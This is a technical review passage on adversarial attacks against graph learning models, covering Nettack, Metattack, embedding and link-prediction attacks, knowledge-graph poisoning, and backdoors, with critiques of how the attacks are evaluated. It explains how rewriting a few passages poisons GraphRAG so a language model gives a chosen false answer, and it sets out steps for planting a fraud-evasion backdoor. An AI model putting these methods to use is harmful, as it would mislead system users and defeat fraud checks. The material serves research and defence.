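The optimised attack was less impressive at lowering a score by adding edges. It beat random additions against LINE. Against DeepWalk, it beat them on Facebook only when the attacker added many edges, and the two were close on Cora, where random additions were already effective and could lower a similarity score by 0.8.

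The difference between the graphs is probably due to their nodes' degrees. If two papers have only two links each and share both, their similarity is 1 in the measure above. Adding six unrelated links to one of them lowers it to 2/√(2 × 8), or 0.5. Facebook users in this network have 44 friends on average. If two users have the same 44 friends, adding six new friends to one of them lowers their similarity only to 0.94. An attacker who wants to hide a relationship between two nodes with few links therefore doesn't need to choose edges carefully.

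Deleting edges directly worked well against DeepWalk in both directions, though the effect varied a lot from pair to pair. LINE's scores changed less. Indirect deletions against DeepWalk also worked better than random ones on average. However, averages over 32 pairs can hide large differences between them. A mean rise of 0.4 could mean that every pair rose by 0.4, or that half rose by 0.8 and the rest didn't change, which would be much worse for the vulnerable half.

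### Lowering average precision

For the availability goal, Sun and colleagues hid 15% of the edges and divided them between a test set and a validation set in a ratio of 2:1. They added an equal number of unlinked pairs to each. They then attacked the test set with 25 to 300 edits. These are some of the resulting AP scores:

| Graph and method | No attack | 100 chosen additions | 300 chosen additions | 300 random additions | 300 chosen deletions | 300 random deletions |
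|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, DeepWalk | 0.917 | 0.666 | 0.503 | 0.922 | 0.835 | 0.913 |
| Cora, LINE | 0.909 | 0.886 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.861 | 0.886 |
| Citeseer, DeepWalk | 0.940 | 0.601 | 0.433 | 0.942 | 0.832 | 0.918 |
| Citeseer, LINE | 0.938 | 0.788 | 0.570 | 0.936 | 0.880 | 0.893 |

A random ranking scores about 0.5 here, so after 300 additions DeepWalk did no better than chance on the Cora test set. On Citeseer it did worse than chance, tending to rank false pairs above true ones. Even 25 additions lowered DeepWalk's AP to 0.832 on Cora and 0.810 on Citeseer.

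Chosen additions did much more damage to DeepWalk than to LINE. On Cora, the damage to DeepWalk also came earlier. DeepWalk lost 0.251 from the first 100 additions and 0.163 from the next 200, while LINE lost only 0.023 and then another 0.120. A test that stopped at 100 additions would have made LINE look almost immune.

Deletions were weaker than additions for both methods. Against LINE on Cora, chosen deletions did less damage than random ones with up to 100 edits. Some of that is noise, since LINE's AP on Cora varied between 0.900 and 0.913 under random additions. Differences of about 0.01 therefore mean little, but a drop from 0.917 to 0.503 is far too large to be noise.

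Unlike in the integrity tests, the simple heuristics failed. Adding 300 edges between the nodes with the highest total degree lowered DeepWalk's AP only to 0.904 on Cora and 0.828 on Citeseer. On Cora, deleting the edges that lie on the most shortest paths had no clear effect on DeepWalk.

The comparison is unfair to the heuristics in the availability tests, so it doesn't establish that availability attacks need optimisation and integrity attacks don't. In the integrity tests, personalised PageRank starts from the target pair, so it uses the same information about the goal as the optimised attack. In the availability tests, only the optimised attack uses the list of test pairs. An attacker with that list could also use a simple rule, such as giving common neighbours to as many false test pairs as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues didn't try this, so their results don't show how much of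 the gap between 0.904 and 0.503 comes from better optimisation and how much from knowing the list.

Heuristics also look better with bigger budgets. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness*, Mara, Lijffijt and colleagues (2022) compared 14 simple attacks on nine embedding methods, with a budget of 20% of the edges in the main comparison. Attacks based on degrees were among the most damaging on average, though they affected node classification more than recovering a graph's links.

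Sun and colleagues also tested whether the edits transfer to other methods. They designed 100, 200 or 300 edits against DeepWalk or LINE, then measured AP for both of these and for node2vec (a variant of DeepWalk with adjustable walks), spectral clustering, and a variational graph autoencoder, which produces its vectors with a graph neural network. Edits designed against DeepWalk transferred best, and additions again did more damage than deletions. The autoencoder was the most robust of the five methods. All these tests concerned the availability goal. The success of personalised PageRank suggests that edits that raise one pair's score might transfer well too, since the heuristic isn't designed for any particular method, but this is a guess.

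### Which edges each attacker chose

To see what kinds of edges the algorithm picks, Sun and colleagues built a co-authorship network of 1,000 researchers from publication records. Half had published the most papers at conferences on machine learning and data mining, and half at conferences on computer security. The network had 27,260 edges within the two fields and 1,014 (3.6% of the total) between them.

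The integrity attacker wanted to lower DeepWalk's similarity score for two Stanford professors, John C. Mitchell in security and Trevor Hastie in machine learning. The attack was indirect and could only delete edges. Deleting five edges, or 0.02% of the total, reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.37. The first two deleted edges lay on the shortest path between the professors, and at least two of the five joined the two fields. Five edges picked at random would include two or more cross-field edges only about 1% of the time.

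The availability attacker added edges to make the embedding worse overall, and 39 of the top 40 joined researchers from different fields. This is a strong preference, but about 21 of 40 random additions would also have crossed between the two fields, because nearly 249,000 pairs of researchers in different fields had no edge, compared with about 222,000 pairs in the same field.

Sun and colleagues suggest that the added edges disrupt the flow of information between the communities, but there may be a more specific explanation. If they drew the test pairs as in the other experiments, about 96% of the true pairs and only 47% of the false ones were in the same field. DeepWalk could then get a good AP largely by scoring pairs in the same field above pairs in different fields. Connecting the fields would raise the scores of more than half of the false pairs and hardly any of the true ones.

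Both attackers used the boundary between the fields. The integrity attacker cut a few connections to separate two particular people, while the availability attacker only added connections, to mix the two communities. The goals alone don't explain this difference, because the integrity attacker could only delete connections. The example also involves a single pair, and the edits would have looked different for two researchers in the same field or for an attacker who wanted to raise a score.

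### Problems with the comparison

The availability attacker optimised its attack against the same pairs that Sun and colleagues used to measure the damage. Citeseer has about 3,670 edges, so if the hidden 15% covers both the test and validation sets, the test set has about 730 pairs. An attacker with 300 edits has one for every two or three of these pairs. The damage to the rest of the network is therefore probably smaller than the low AP implies.

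The attacker also knows which test pairs are real links. Those links are hidden from the embedding method because they represent the ones the system is supposed to predict. On a social network, they would be friendships that the platform doesn't know about yet. A fairer test would let the attacker hide some of the visible links and optimise the attack on those, and would then measure AP on links hidden from both the attacker and the model.

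Other work only partly avoids this problem. Bojchevski and Günnemann also designed a general attack on DeepWalk that doesn't use test pairs. It looks for edits that maximise the error of the best possible factorisation of DeepWalk's matrix. But they measured the damage by node classification, so the results don't show how much AP for links would fall. Their separate link-prediction attack again uses known pairs, a random 10% of the edges and three times as many unlinked pairs. It lowered performance on Cora by almost 10% when it flipped about 12.5% of the edges. Deleting edges did more damage than adding them, unlike in Sun and colleagues' results.

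The problem also arises for networks that record when each interaction happened. Lee, Lee and Shin (2023) let the attacker observe all the data in *Spear and Shield*. Pal, Bachina and colleagues (2025) objected in *LoReTTA* that real attackers often see only the training portion. They limited their own attacker to that portion and reran the earlier attack so that it poisoned only the training data. This is a better availability test because the attacker can't tailor the edits to the test interactions.

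The integrity results have a different weakness, because a higher score may not change what the platform recommends. Suppose the platform shows the teacher five accounts, and the lowest of them scores 0.85. An attack that raises the scam account from 0.10 to 0.80 doesn't get it recommended, but an attack that raises another scam account from 0.80 to 0.90 does. Sun and colleagues report the average rise in score, and by that measure the first attack does seven times as well as the second.

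Recommender research has measures that come closer to the attacker's aim. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists the change in predicted rating alongside the change in rank and the hit ratio, which is how often the promoted item appears in the top K recommendations. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) defines the attacker's goal as making the model misclassify chosen links, so a change that leaves the prediction correct doesn't count. A change in score is a suitable measure when the score is the output, as in predicting how strong a link is. *IGA-LWP* (2026) studies attacks on that task.

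Finally, Sun and colleagues give inconsistent edge counts for their graphs. They list 2,708 nodes and 2,708 edges for Cora. The edge count is probably a misprint, since other papers count between 5,069 and 5,429 edges, depending on the version of the dataset. For Citeseer they list 2,110 nodes and 7,336 edges, which evidently counts every edge twice. Mara and colleagues count 3,668 edges for the same number of nodes. Bojchevski and Günnemann also list 7,336 edges but describe 250 edits as 6.8% of the total, which is correct only if the graph has about 3,670.

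These errors change how the two graphs compare. With the printed counts, 300 edits are 11% of the edges in Cora and 4% of those in Citeseer. DeepWalk's AP fell further on Citeseer, so it would seem to lose about three times as much AP there per percentage point of budget. With the correct counts of 5,278 edges for Cora and 3,668 for Citeseer, the budgets are 5.7% and 8.2%, and DeepWalk lost slightly less AP per percentage point on Citeseer than on Cora.

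## Attacks on a chosen node or relationship

Sun and colleagues counted any rise or fall in a pair's score as progress for the integrity attacker. An attack on a classifier succeeds only when another class scores higher than the currently predicted one, so the attacker's objective has to compare the scores of different classes.

### How Nettack chooses edits

Nettack, the 2018 attack by Zügner and colleagues, looks for the permitted graph on which this quantity is as high as possible:

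ln Z*(v, c) − ln Z*(v, c_old), for whichever class c ≠ c_old makes it highest

Z*(v, c) is the probability the model assigns to class c for the target v after training on the altered graph, and c_old is the target's original class. If c_old has a probability of 0.7 and the most probable wrong class has 0.2, the log ratio of the wrong class to c_old is ln(0.2/0.7), or −1.25. If an attack changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.5, the log ratio rises to 0.22. A positive value means that the model misclassifies the target.

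Computing Z* exactly would require training a new model for every candidate edit. In a direct attack on one paper in Cora-ML, the first edge change alone would take 2,809 training runs. Nettack uses its linear surrogate instead, with the weights W fixed. Softmax divides the values for all classes by the same sum, which cancels out in the difference of logarithms, so the loss becomes

L = (highest entry of row v of Â²XW among the wrong classes) − (entry for c_old)

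The algorithm then works as follows:

1. List every edge and every word that the attacker may add or remove.
2. Calculate L after each of these edits.
3. Make the edit with the highest L.
4. Repeat from the altered graph until the budget runs out.

The earlier example of three papers shows what step 2 produces. The target is paper a, whose original class is neuroscience and whose only edge is to b. Paper c contains "protein" three times.

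| Edit | Neuroscience score of a | Biochemistry score of a | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Delete edge a–b | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Add "protein" once to a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Add edge b–c | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Add edge a–c | 0.44 | 1.02 | 0.58 |

A direct attacker would add the edge a–c. An influencer attacker who controls only b would add b–c, which barely succeeds because c's words count for less when they reach a through b. Deleting a–b would backfire, since b contains neither word and only dilutes the evidence in a.

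Nettack can test thousands of edits quickly because XW doesn't change when an edge does. Only row v of Â² matters, most of its entries are zero, and Zügner and colleagues derived a formula that updates each entry in constant time. Words are even easier. For a fixed rival class c, flipping word i in paper u changes L by an amount proportional to

[Â²]ᵥᵤ · (Wᵢ,c − Wᵢ,c_old)

The best words therefore favour the rival class strongly and belong to papers with a strong connection to the target.

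Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *DeepInsight*, worked out which edges this procedure prefers. When the attacker links the target to a node j with which it shares no neighbours, j's own features get the weight

(1/√(dᵥdⱼ)) · (1/dᵥ + 1/dⱼ)

where each d is the number of neighbours plus one, counted after the edit. Take a target that had three links, so dᵥ is now 5. A new neighbour that had one link gets a weight of 0.14, while one that had 48 links gets 0.014. Nettack therefore tends to pick new neighbours with few links, and it also favours edges that give the target common neighbours with other nodes. For a real attacker this is convenient, because new fake accounts have few links anyway.

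### Early results on single nodes

Zügner and colleagues chose 40 targets in each of five runs, all of which the surrogate had classified correctly. Ten had the highest classification margins, ten had the lowest, and 20 were random. They retrained a GCN after each attack and report the share of targets that it still classified correctly, with a budget of the target's degree plus two:

| Attack | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
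|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| Nettack, direct | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| Gradient method, direct | 3% | 7% | 41% |
| Random edges to other classes, direct | 61% | 60% | 36% |
| Nettack, influencer | 67% | 62% | 86% |

The gradient method estimates the effect of an edge from the slope of the loss. Because an edge is either present or absent, the slope can be a poor guide to how much the loss changes when the edge is added or removed, and in some cases it had the wrong sign. On PolBlogs, the gradient method did less damage than random edges.

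Adding random edges at the target also did more damage than the optimised influencer attack on all three graphs. The margin was small on Citeseer but 50 percentage points on PolBlogs. Access to the target seems to matter more than a good algorithm, although the random attacker did know which nodes belonged to other classes.

Nodes with many links were only slightly harder to attack. The share of targets classified correctly fell from 87.8% to 0.3% among those with one to five links, and from 100% to 5% among those with more than 100. But the attack was allowed more edits on targets with more links, up to 102 for a target with 100 links, so these results don't show how well such a node would withstand five.

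These early results are for undefended models on graphs of fewer than 3,000 nodes, and the attack budget was large enough to change the correct answer for many targets.

### Hiding or creating one link

*Adversarial Attacks on Link Prediction Algorithms Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Lin, Ji and Li, 2020) adapts this approach to link prediction by attacking SEAL, a model that examines the part of the graph around a pair of nodes rather than comparing their stored embeddings. SEAL extracts the subgraph within one or two steps of the pair, labels each node by its position relative to the two, and uses a graph neural network to classify the subgraph as "link" or "no link". This is a white-box evasion attack because the attacker knows the model and the full graph, and the model stays fixed.

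The attack targets one link at a time rather than a whole test set, although the paper describes the result as a loss of SEAL's "availability" and reports AUC, the chance that a random true link scores higher than a random false one. For one pair of nodes, the objective maximises the log-probability of the opposite answer minus that of the original answer. Each run covers only 20 target links, ten true and ten false, and each link has its own budget, equal to the sum of its two nodes' degrees.

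AUC also measures nearly the same thing as the success rate in this test. If all 20 attacks succeed, SEAL scores every true link below the threshold and every false link above it, so the AUC is 0. On a network of 332 US airports with 2,126 links, the average degree is 12.8, so 20 typical pairs would have a combined budget of about 512 edits, or 24% of the links. An availability attacker would rarely be able to make that many edits for 20 pairs.

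The first of two algorithms tries every edit that can affect the small graph, while the second considers only edits that change the pair's common neighbours. The second algorithm hides a link by deleting edges among nodes close to both ends, and creates one by adding edges that turn other nodes into common neighbours. It adds some of these edges in pairs, joining an outside node to both sides at once, since greedy search can miss two edges that are useful only together.

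These are the average success rates:

| Network | Full search | Common neighbours only | Full search, 25% of nodes controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | 96.3% | 98% | 66.3% |
| Co-authors in network science | 100% | 79% | 97.5% |
| Neurons of a worm | 87.5% | 82% | 72.5% |
| Political blogs | 82.5% | 78% | 69.9% |

Attacks on well-connected pairs succeeded less often, even though the attack budgets for those pairs were larger. When the attacker controlled 25% of the nodes in the airport network, the success rate was 91% for pairs with a combined degree below 30 and 44% for those above 90.

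The edits also worked against simple link-prediction formulas that count common neighbours or paths. Except in the co-author network, they had little effect on preferential attachment, which multiplies the two nodes' degrees and ignores which nodes they link to. Lin and colleagues don't report separate success rates for hiding and creating links, so their results don't show which is easier.

### Pushing one fact down in a knowledge graph

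In a knowledge graph, each edge also has a type. A fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Sam, allied with, Joe). A model learns a vector for each entity and each relation, and uses these vectors to score triples missing from the graph. DistMult, one of the simplest models, multiplies the three vectors entry by entry and adds up the products.

A bank that wants to know whether Sam is allied with Joe would look at how the triple (Sam, allied with, Joe) ranks against alternatives. The model scores the triples formed by replacing Joe with every other entity, and then those formed by replacing Sam, leaving out triples already known to be true. If Joe scores 0.9 and the next best candidate scores 0.8, Joe ranks first. If an attacker lowers Joe's score to 0.7, he ranks second. The usual measure is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank. This attack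 halves Joe's reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5.

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, let the attacker add or delete a single fact that shares an entity with the target. The attacker sees the trained vectors, and the victim then retrains on the altered graph.

To choose a deletion, the attacker estimates how much each neighbouring fact influenced the prediction of the target fact. One method multiplies the vectors in each fact entry by entry, then takes the cosine between the neighbouring fact's product and the target's. Another compares the gradients that the two facts produce during training. A third, the influence function, approximates how the trained vectors would change if the neighbouring fact were missing, and requires the most computation. To choose an addition, the attacker copies the most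 influential fact but replaces the entity it doesn't share with the target with the most dissimilar entity in the graph. The false fact should weaken the influence of the true one.

The test used 100 target facts that all ranked first before the attack, so MRR started at 1. These are the values for DistMult after retraining:

| Graph and edit | Random edit anywhere | Random edit near the target | Best chosen edit |
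|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, deletion | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| WN18RR, addition | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| FB15k-237, deletion | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| FB15k-237, addition | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

On FB15k-237 (general facts), MRR fell to about 0.67 after a random edit far from the target, which should have had little effect. Retraining is probably the cause, because every target started in first place and any random variation between training runs could only lower its rank. The chosen deletion accounts for a further drop of about 0.12 on FB15k-237, compared with 0.72 on WN18RR (relations between words).

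Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the difference to density. A target in WN18RR has few neighbouring facts, so removing one can remove most of the evidence. In FB15k-237, a group of facts probably supports each prediction. Additions were weaker because the supporting fact stays in the graph. For most models, the cosine estimate, which takes little computation, worked about as well as the influence function, or better. The exception was ConvE, a deeper model. On WN18RR, the cosine method reduced its MRR only to 0.87, while a gradient method reduced it to 0.17.

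### Poisoning the graph behind a language model

Some question-answering systems build a knowledge graph automatically. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives passages from a document collection along with the question. GraphRAG first uses a language model to extract entities and relations from every passage, then merges them into one graph. It divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, summarizes each community, and answers questions from the relevant summaries. An attacker who can edit the documents can therefore change the graph without direct access to it.

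Ordinary RAG attacks plant a passage that resembles the expected question and contains the false answer. *KEPo* (2026) explains that this works poorly against GraphRAG because the planted text forms an isolated piece of the graph, which ranks low in retrieval. KEPo instead fabricates a path along which existing knowledge appears to evolve into the attacker's claim. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) also found that the graph weakens older attacks, but that one poisoned text can affect several questions that depend on the same relation.

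Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, studied an attacker who can't add documents but can change words in existing ones, for instance on Wikipedia. Their targeted attack tries to make the system give a particular false answer. It first takes the entity at the centre of the question and scores each community that contains it:

V = (1 + D)(1 + C) / log(1 + L)

D is the entity's degree in the community, C measures how many shortest paths run through it, and L is the length of the community's summary. A high V means the entity is central and the summary has little other text to outweigh a change. Within the best community, the attacker ranks the passages about the entity and its direct neighbours. Centrality counts for 50% of a passage's score, similarity to the question for 30% and emotional tone for 20%. A language model then rewrites the top passages to support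 the false answer.

On three documents, this attack produced the intended answer for 89.5% to 93.1% of the targeted questions, against about 70% for an earlier RAG attack. The success rate was 55.8% with one rewritten passage, 81.3% with two and 91.2% with three. Each document had only 20 to 30 questions, and a language model judged the answers, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The attacker supposedly has no access to the graph, but the formula for V requires it. Presumably the attacker builds a copy from the public text, in which case the attack depends on that copy resembling the real graph.

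Wen and colleagues stress that the attack changed as few as 48 words out of 94,496 in *The Little Prince*. On average, it changed 155 words in the book and 325 in a shorter article on the 2007–2008 financial crisis. English translations of *The Little Prince* have about 17,000 words, so 94,496 is probably a count of characters. In that case, the average attack changed almost 1% of the book rather than 0.16%.

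An availability attack in the same study replaces pronouns and varies names so that GraphRAG no longer links mentions of the same person or thing, and splits one entity into several nodes. Changing about 30 to 60 words per document reduced accuracy from 95% to 50%. In the graph of an article on the Russo-Ukrainian War, the number of edges rose only from 379 to 390, but just 28% of the original edges survived. Some of this turnover may be normal, because a language model can extract somewhat different relations from the same text each time. Wen and colleagues don't report a second extraction from the clean text.

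The targeted attack rewrites the text about a single entity, while the other attack leaves local meaning intact but breaks the references that keep the graph connected.

### Lowering one node's rank with deletions alone

An attacker may also want a search system to stop showing a particular document or person. *Graph Poisoning for Node Rank Manipulation* (Hosseini, Hamidi Rad et al., submitted to WWW 2026) describes an attack that lowers a node's rank by deleting one to five of its edges. The paper calls the attack black-box because the attacker sees no weights or gradients and doesn't retrain the model. But the attacker does observe the target's average similarity score over the queries it is relevant to.

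The attacker first tries deleting each of the target's edges and records how far J falls, counting any rise as zero. The attacker then draws several random samples of the target's neighbourhood and trains a small model to predict each edge's recorded drop from its surroundings in each sample. Finally, the attacker averages each edge's predictions across samples and deletes the edges with the highest averages.

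The table shows how many places, on average, targets fell in the rankings of GCA, one of the two retrieval models tested. Negative numbers mean that targets rose.

| Method | PubMed, 1 deletion | PubMed, 5 deletions | CoraFull, 1 deletion | CoraFull, 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | 37.8 | 81.1 | 11.4 | 28.3 |
| Cut links to low-degree neighbours | 10.6 | 25.0 | 2.8 | 13.2 |
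| Random | −2.6 | −14.4 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| Nettack | −6.0 | −30.1 | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The negative numbers show that deleting links doesn't reliably make a node less prominent. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that some edges carry noise, so removing them improves the node's embedding, much as deleting a–b strengthened paper a's original class. They blame Nettack's poor results on its linear surrogate. A simpler explanation is that Nettack looks for edits that change a node's class, and those don't necessarily lower its rank.

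The method clearly outperforms the others in the table, but it is less clear why. Before training the small model, the attacker has already measured the effect of deleting each edge on its own. The paper doesn't compare the method with the obvious alternative of deleting the edges with the largest measured drops. It also reports average falls in rank without the starting ranks. A fall of 81 places would hide a first-place result, but nobody would notice a fall from 5,000th to 5,081st among PubMed's 19,717 papers.

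Few outsiders could carry out the trial deletions on a live system. A site's operator might be able to remove links and watch the site's search position, but the target would then usually be the operator's own page.

### Backdoors

In all these attacks, the attacker has to choose new edits for each target. A backdoor avoids this by training the model to respond to a trigger, such as a small group of nodes with unusual features. The model then behaves normally on normal inputs but gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, as Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) describe for text classifiers in *CleanBattack*. A backdoor is an integrity attack because each use changes a chosen prediction, but the attacker needn't know the targets when planting it.

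On a marketplace's graph of accounts, the attack could work like this:

1. The fraudster attaches the trigger to some accounts in the training data and gets them labelled honest.
2. The model trains on these accounts and learns to associate the trigger with honesty.
3. Later, the fraudster attaches the same trigger to any fraudulent account, and the model classifies it as honest.

If the fraudster attaches the trigger to known fraudsters and changes their labels in the first step, anyone who checks the labels will find obvious mistakes. *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) notes that simple filtering can catch such examples. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks for Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) adds that real attackers usually can't alter training labels at all.

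A clean-label backdoor uses only correctly labelled accounts, which here means honest ones. But the model can already recognise those accounts as honest from their other features, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason clean-label attacks tend to be less effective on whole-graph classification. Xia and colleagues nevertheless report a 100% success rate for a clean-label attack on GraphSAGE, a common graph neural network, while accuracy on clean nodes fell by at most 0.5%.

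Backdoors can also target link prediction, where the trigger makes the model predict a link between two unlinked nodes. Some earlier attacks used a single added node as the trigger. According to *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (2025), such a node stands out because its features and links don't fit its surroundings, and methods that optimise the trigger with gradients scale poorly to large graphs. Mo, Xu and Xing present a clean-label version in *Clean-label backdoor attack on link prediction task* (*Cybersecurity*, 2025).

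A backdoor makes most sense for an attacker who has many targets or doesn't know them yet, because one trigger works on any number of them.

### Which goals are harder

Nettack accepts any wrong class, and a backdoor needs a particular one. For the best possible attack, a particular wrong answer can never be easier than any wrong answer, because every altered graph that produces the particular one also produces a wrong one. It is often harder. Suppose a paper scores 2.0 for its correct class, 1.7 for a second class and 0.4 for a third. An attacker who accepts any error has to close a gap of 0.3, while one who wants the third class has to close a gap of 1.6. The second attacker also has to keep the other wrong classes down, so the objective becomes

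score of the desired class − highest score among all other classes

When there are only two classes, as in Lin and colleagues' work, causing any error is the same as causing a chosen one. With a language model, these goals may be very different, since a question usually has countless wrong answers. The targeted GraphRAG attack's 93.1% success rate is for producing the intended answer, which is more impressive than causing arbitrary errors at the same rate.

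An attacker can try to promote or demote an item in a ranking. Demoting a top result should usually be easier than promoting an obscure one. Suppose a site ranks 1,000 accounts and shows a user the top five. The account in fifth place disappears as soon as one other account passes it, but an account in 500th place has to pass 495 others to appear. Random disturbances also help push a top result down, as with the retrained models on FB15k-237, but they rarely carry a low-ranked item to the top.

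Demotion is harder when the target has many links, because each deletion or misleading addition changes only a small part of the evidence. It also depends on which edges the attacker can change. Users can end their own friendships without anyone's consent, but someone who wants to hide a friendship between two other people may have no relevant edge they can delete.

There is little direct evidence on this question. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested only demotion, as did Hosseini and colleagues, and Lin and colleagues pooled promotion and demotion. The two goals can also overlap, since promoting a target's rivals demotes the target. Bhardwaj and colleagues mention an earlier attack of their own that does this by adding facts to support decoys.

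### Side effects an integrity attacker avoids

An integrity attacker who visibly damages other users' predictions may be caught, as with the scammer, and the platform may then retrain its model on cleaned data. Nettack's objective contains only the target's scores, so it does not penalize errors on other nodes. Nettack relies on the budget and the tests for unnoticeable edits to keep those errors rare. An attacker who wanted fewer such errors could subtract a penalty from the objective for every other prediction that changes, as in the hybrid attack on recommender systems.

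Backdoor attackers have an especially strong reason to preserve accuracy on clean data, because they need the victim to keep using the poisoned model. This is why Xia and colleagues report the 0.5% drop along with the success rate. For their targeted attack, Wen and colleagues measured the answers to the targeted questions but not whether other answers changed, although many questions can depend on the same community summary.

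The edits can also reveal the attack. Zhu and colleagues trained a detector on structural features of the target and its surroundings, such as degree and clustering. Using only the most informative feature, it recognised nodes attacked by Nettack with over 75% accuracy. That would be too inaccurate for searching a large network. If the detector wrongly flagged 25% of unattacked accounts and one account in 1,000 had been attacked, it would raise about 250 false alarms for each attacked account. It could still help an investigator who already suspected a few accounts.

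Some attackers might accept a lower success rate to avoid such traces. Bhardwaj and colleagues cite work by Banerjee and colleagues on knowledge graphs in which the attacker tries to reduce the risk of exposure rather than make the attack more effective.

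## Attacks on overall accuracy

An availability attacker wants errors everywhere, whereas an integrity attacker may try to avoid side effects on other users. The availability attacker has to decide how to spread a limited number of changes over thousands of nodes. Most availability attacks are poisoning attacks, so the attacker also has to predict what a model will learn from the altered graph.

### Choosing a graph that trains a bad model

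This is a two-level problem. The defender picks the weights θ that best fit the labelled nodes, and the attacker picks a graph knowing that the defender will do so:

choose A′ to maximise L_attack(θ*, A′), where θ* is the θ that minimises L_train(θ, A′)

L_train is the loss on the labelled nodes during training, and L_attack measures the errors after training. Each candidate graph has its own θ*, so choosing even the first edit exactly would take about 3.9 million training runs on Cora-ML, one for each pair of papers.

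Nettack's shortcut of treating the model's weights as fixed works well enough for a single target, but the change in the weights can matter far more in an attack on the whole graph. Zügner and Günnemann used Metattack to alter 25% of the edges in Cora-ML. With weights trained on the clean graph, the model's accuracy was 85% on the clean graph and 83% on the altered one. With weights trained on the altered graph, its accuracy was only about 50%, even on the clean graph. The edits hardly affect a model that has already been trained, so testing them as an evasion attack would have shown a loss of only two percentage points.

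### Differentiating through training

Metattack treats the adjacency matrix as if it were a setting of the training procedure, like the step size. Training by gradient descent repeats one formula:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L_train(θₜ, A)

where α is the step size and ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Because every step is an ordinary formula, the attacker can follow the chain of derivatives from the final loss back through all the steps to A. The result is the meta-gradient, which estimates how a small change in each entry of A would change the loss after training.

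Suppose a model has one weight θ, which starts at 0, and its training loss is ½(θ − a)², where a is one entry of the adjacency matrix A. With a learning rate of α = 0.5, the weight is 0.5a after one step and 0.75a after two, so the derivative of the final weight with respect to a is 0.75. Treating the trained weight as a constant takes less computation but gives a derivative of 0, which misses the effect of a on training. When Zügner and Günnemann tried this shortcut with a 5% budget on Cora-ML, the GCN's misclassification rate rose only from 16.6% to 17.2%.

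The full attack works like this:

1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to guess the labels of the unlabelled nodes.
2. Train a new surrogate from random weights for 100 steps on the current graph, using only the real labels.
3. Compute its loss on the unlabelled nodes as if the guesses were correct, and differentiate through all 100 steps.
4. Score every possible flip. For an unlinked pair, the score is the meta-gradient. For a linked pair, it is the meta-gradient times −1, because deleting an edge lowers the entry from 1 to 0.
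5. Make the permitted flip with the highest score and return to step 2, until the budget runs out.

If a linked pair has a meta-gradient of −0.3 and an unlinked pair has one of 0.2, the attacker deletes the link. The surrogate is the same linear model that Nettack uses. Edits must pass Nettack's degree test and must not leave any node without edges.

With a budget of 399 edits on Cora-ML, the full attack takes 399 training runs. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes, which limits it to graphs of about 20,000 nodes on an ordinary graphics card. A lighter version adds up the gradients from each training step without tracking how one step depends on the last. It raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML to 21.8%, compared with 24.5% for the full attack. Tracking more steps doesn't always do more damage. When the full attack used 10 steps instead of 100, the error rate rose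 from 24.5% to 29.7% on Cora-ML but fell from 34.6% to 29.9% on Citeseer.

### Two substitutes for the test error

The attacker wants errors on unlabelled nodes but doesn't know their true classes. The attacker can instead maximise the training loss on the labelled nodes, since a model that can't fit its training data will probably do badly on the unlabelled nodes too. But a model can also fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on unlabelled nodes, and maximising the training loss doesn't favour attacks that cause this kind of failure.

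The other substitute is the self-training loss, which uses the guessed labels, as in the steps above. Only 10% of the nodes had labels in these experiments, so the self-training loss covered nine times as many nodes, at the price of some wrong guesses. These are the GCN's misclassification rates after retraining:

| Graph and loss | No attack | 1% of edges | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, training loss | 16.6% | 16.2% | 22.0% | 37.3% |
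| Cora-ML, self-training loss | 16.6% | 17.0% | 24.5% | 34.5% |
| Citeseer, training loss | 28.5% | 28.3% | 30.3% | 31.8% |
| Citeseer, self-training loss | 28.5% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| PolBlogs, training loss | 6.4% | 9.4% | 16.3% | 28.7% |
| PolBlogs, self-training loss | 6.4% | 11.4% | 22.5% | 26.1% |

With 5% of the edges changed, the self-training loss did more damage than the training loss on all three graphs, but at 10% the training loss did more on Cora-ML and PolBlogs. At 1%, neither version did much damage to the citation networks.

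Comparing datasets at the same percentage budget is misleading. PolBlogs looks the most fragile, but its nodes have far more edges, so a 5% budget allows 835 edits, or 0.68 per blog, compared with 0.14 per paper on Cora-ML and 0.09 on Citeseer. The damage on PolBlogs was also much greater for DeepWalk embeddings. With the self-training loss and a 5% budget, the error rate of a classifier trained on these embeddings rose from 5.3% to 59.0%, worse than random guessing between the two classes.

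Zügner and Günnemann also turned Nettack into an availability attack by picking a new random target for every edit. On Citeseer, the only graph where it finished within three days, this attack raised the GCN's error rate to 31.9% with a 5% budget. Metattack raised it further with the self-training loss, but not as far with the training loss. Against DeepWalk, Nettack did more damage than either version of Metattack.

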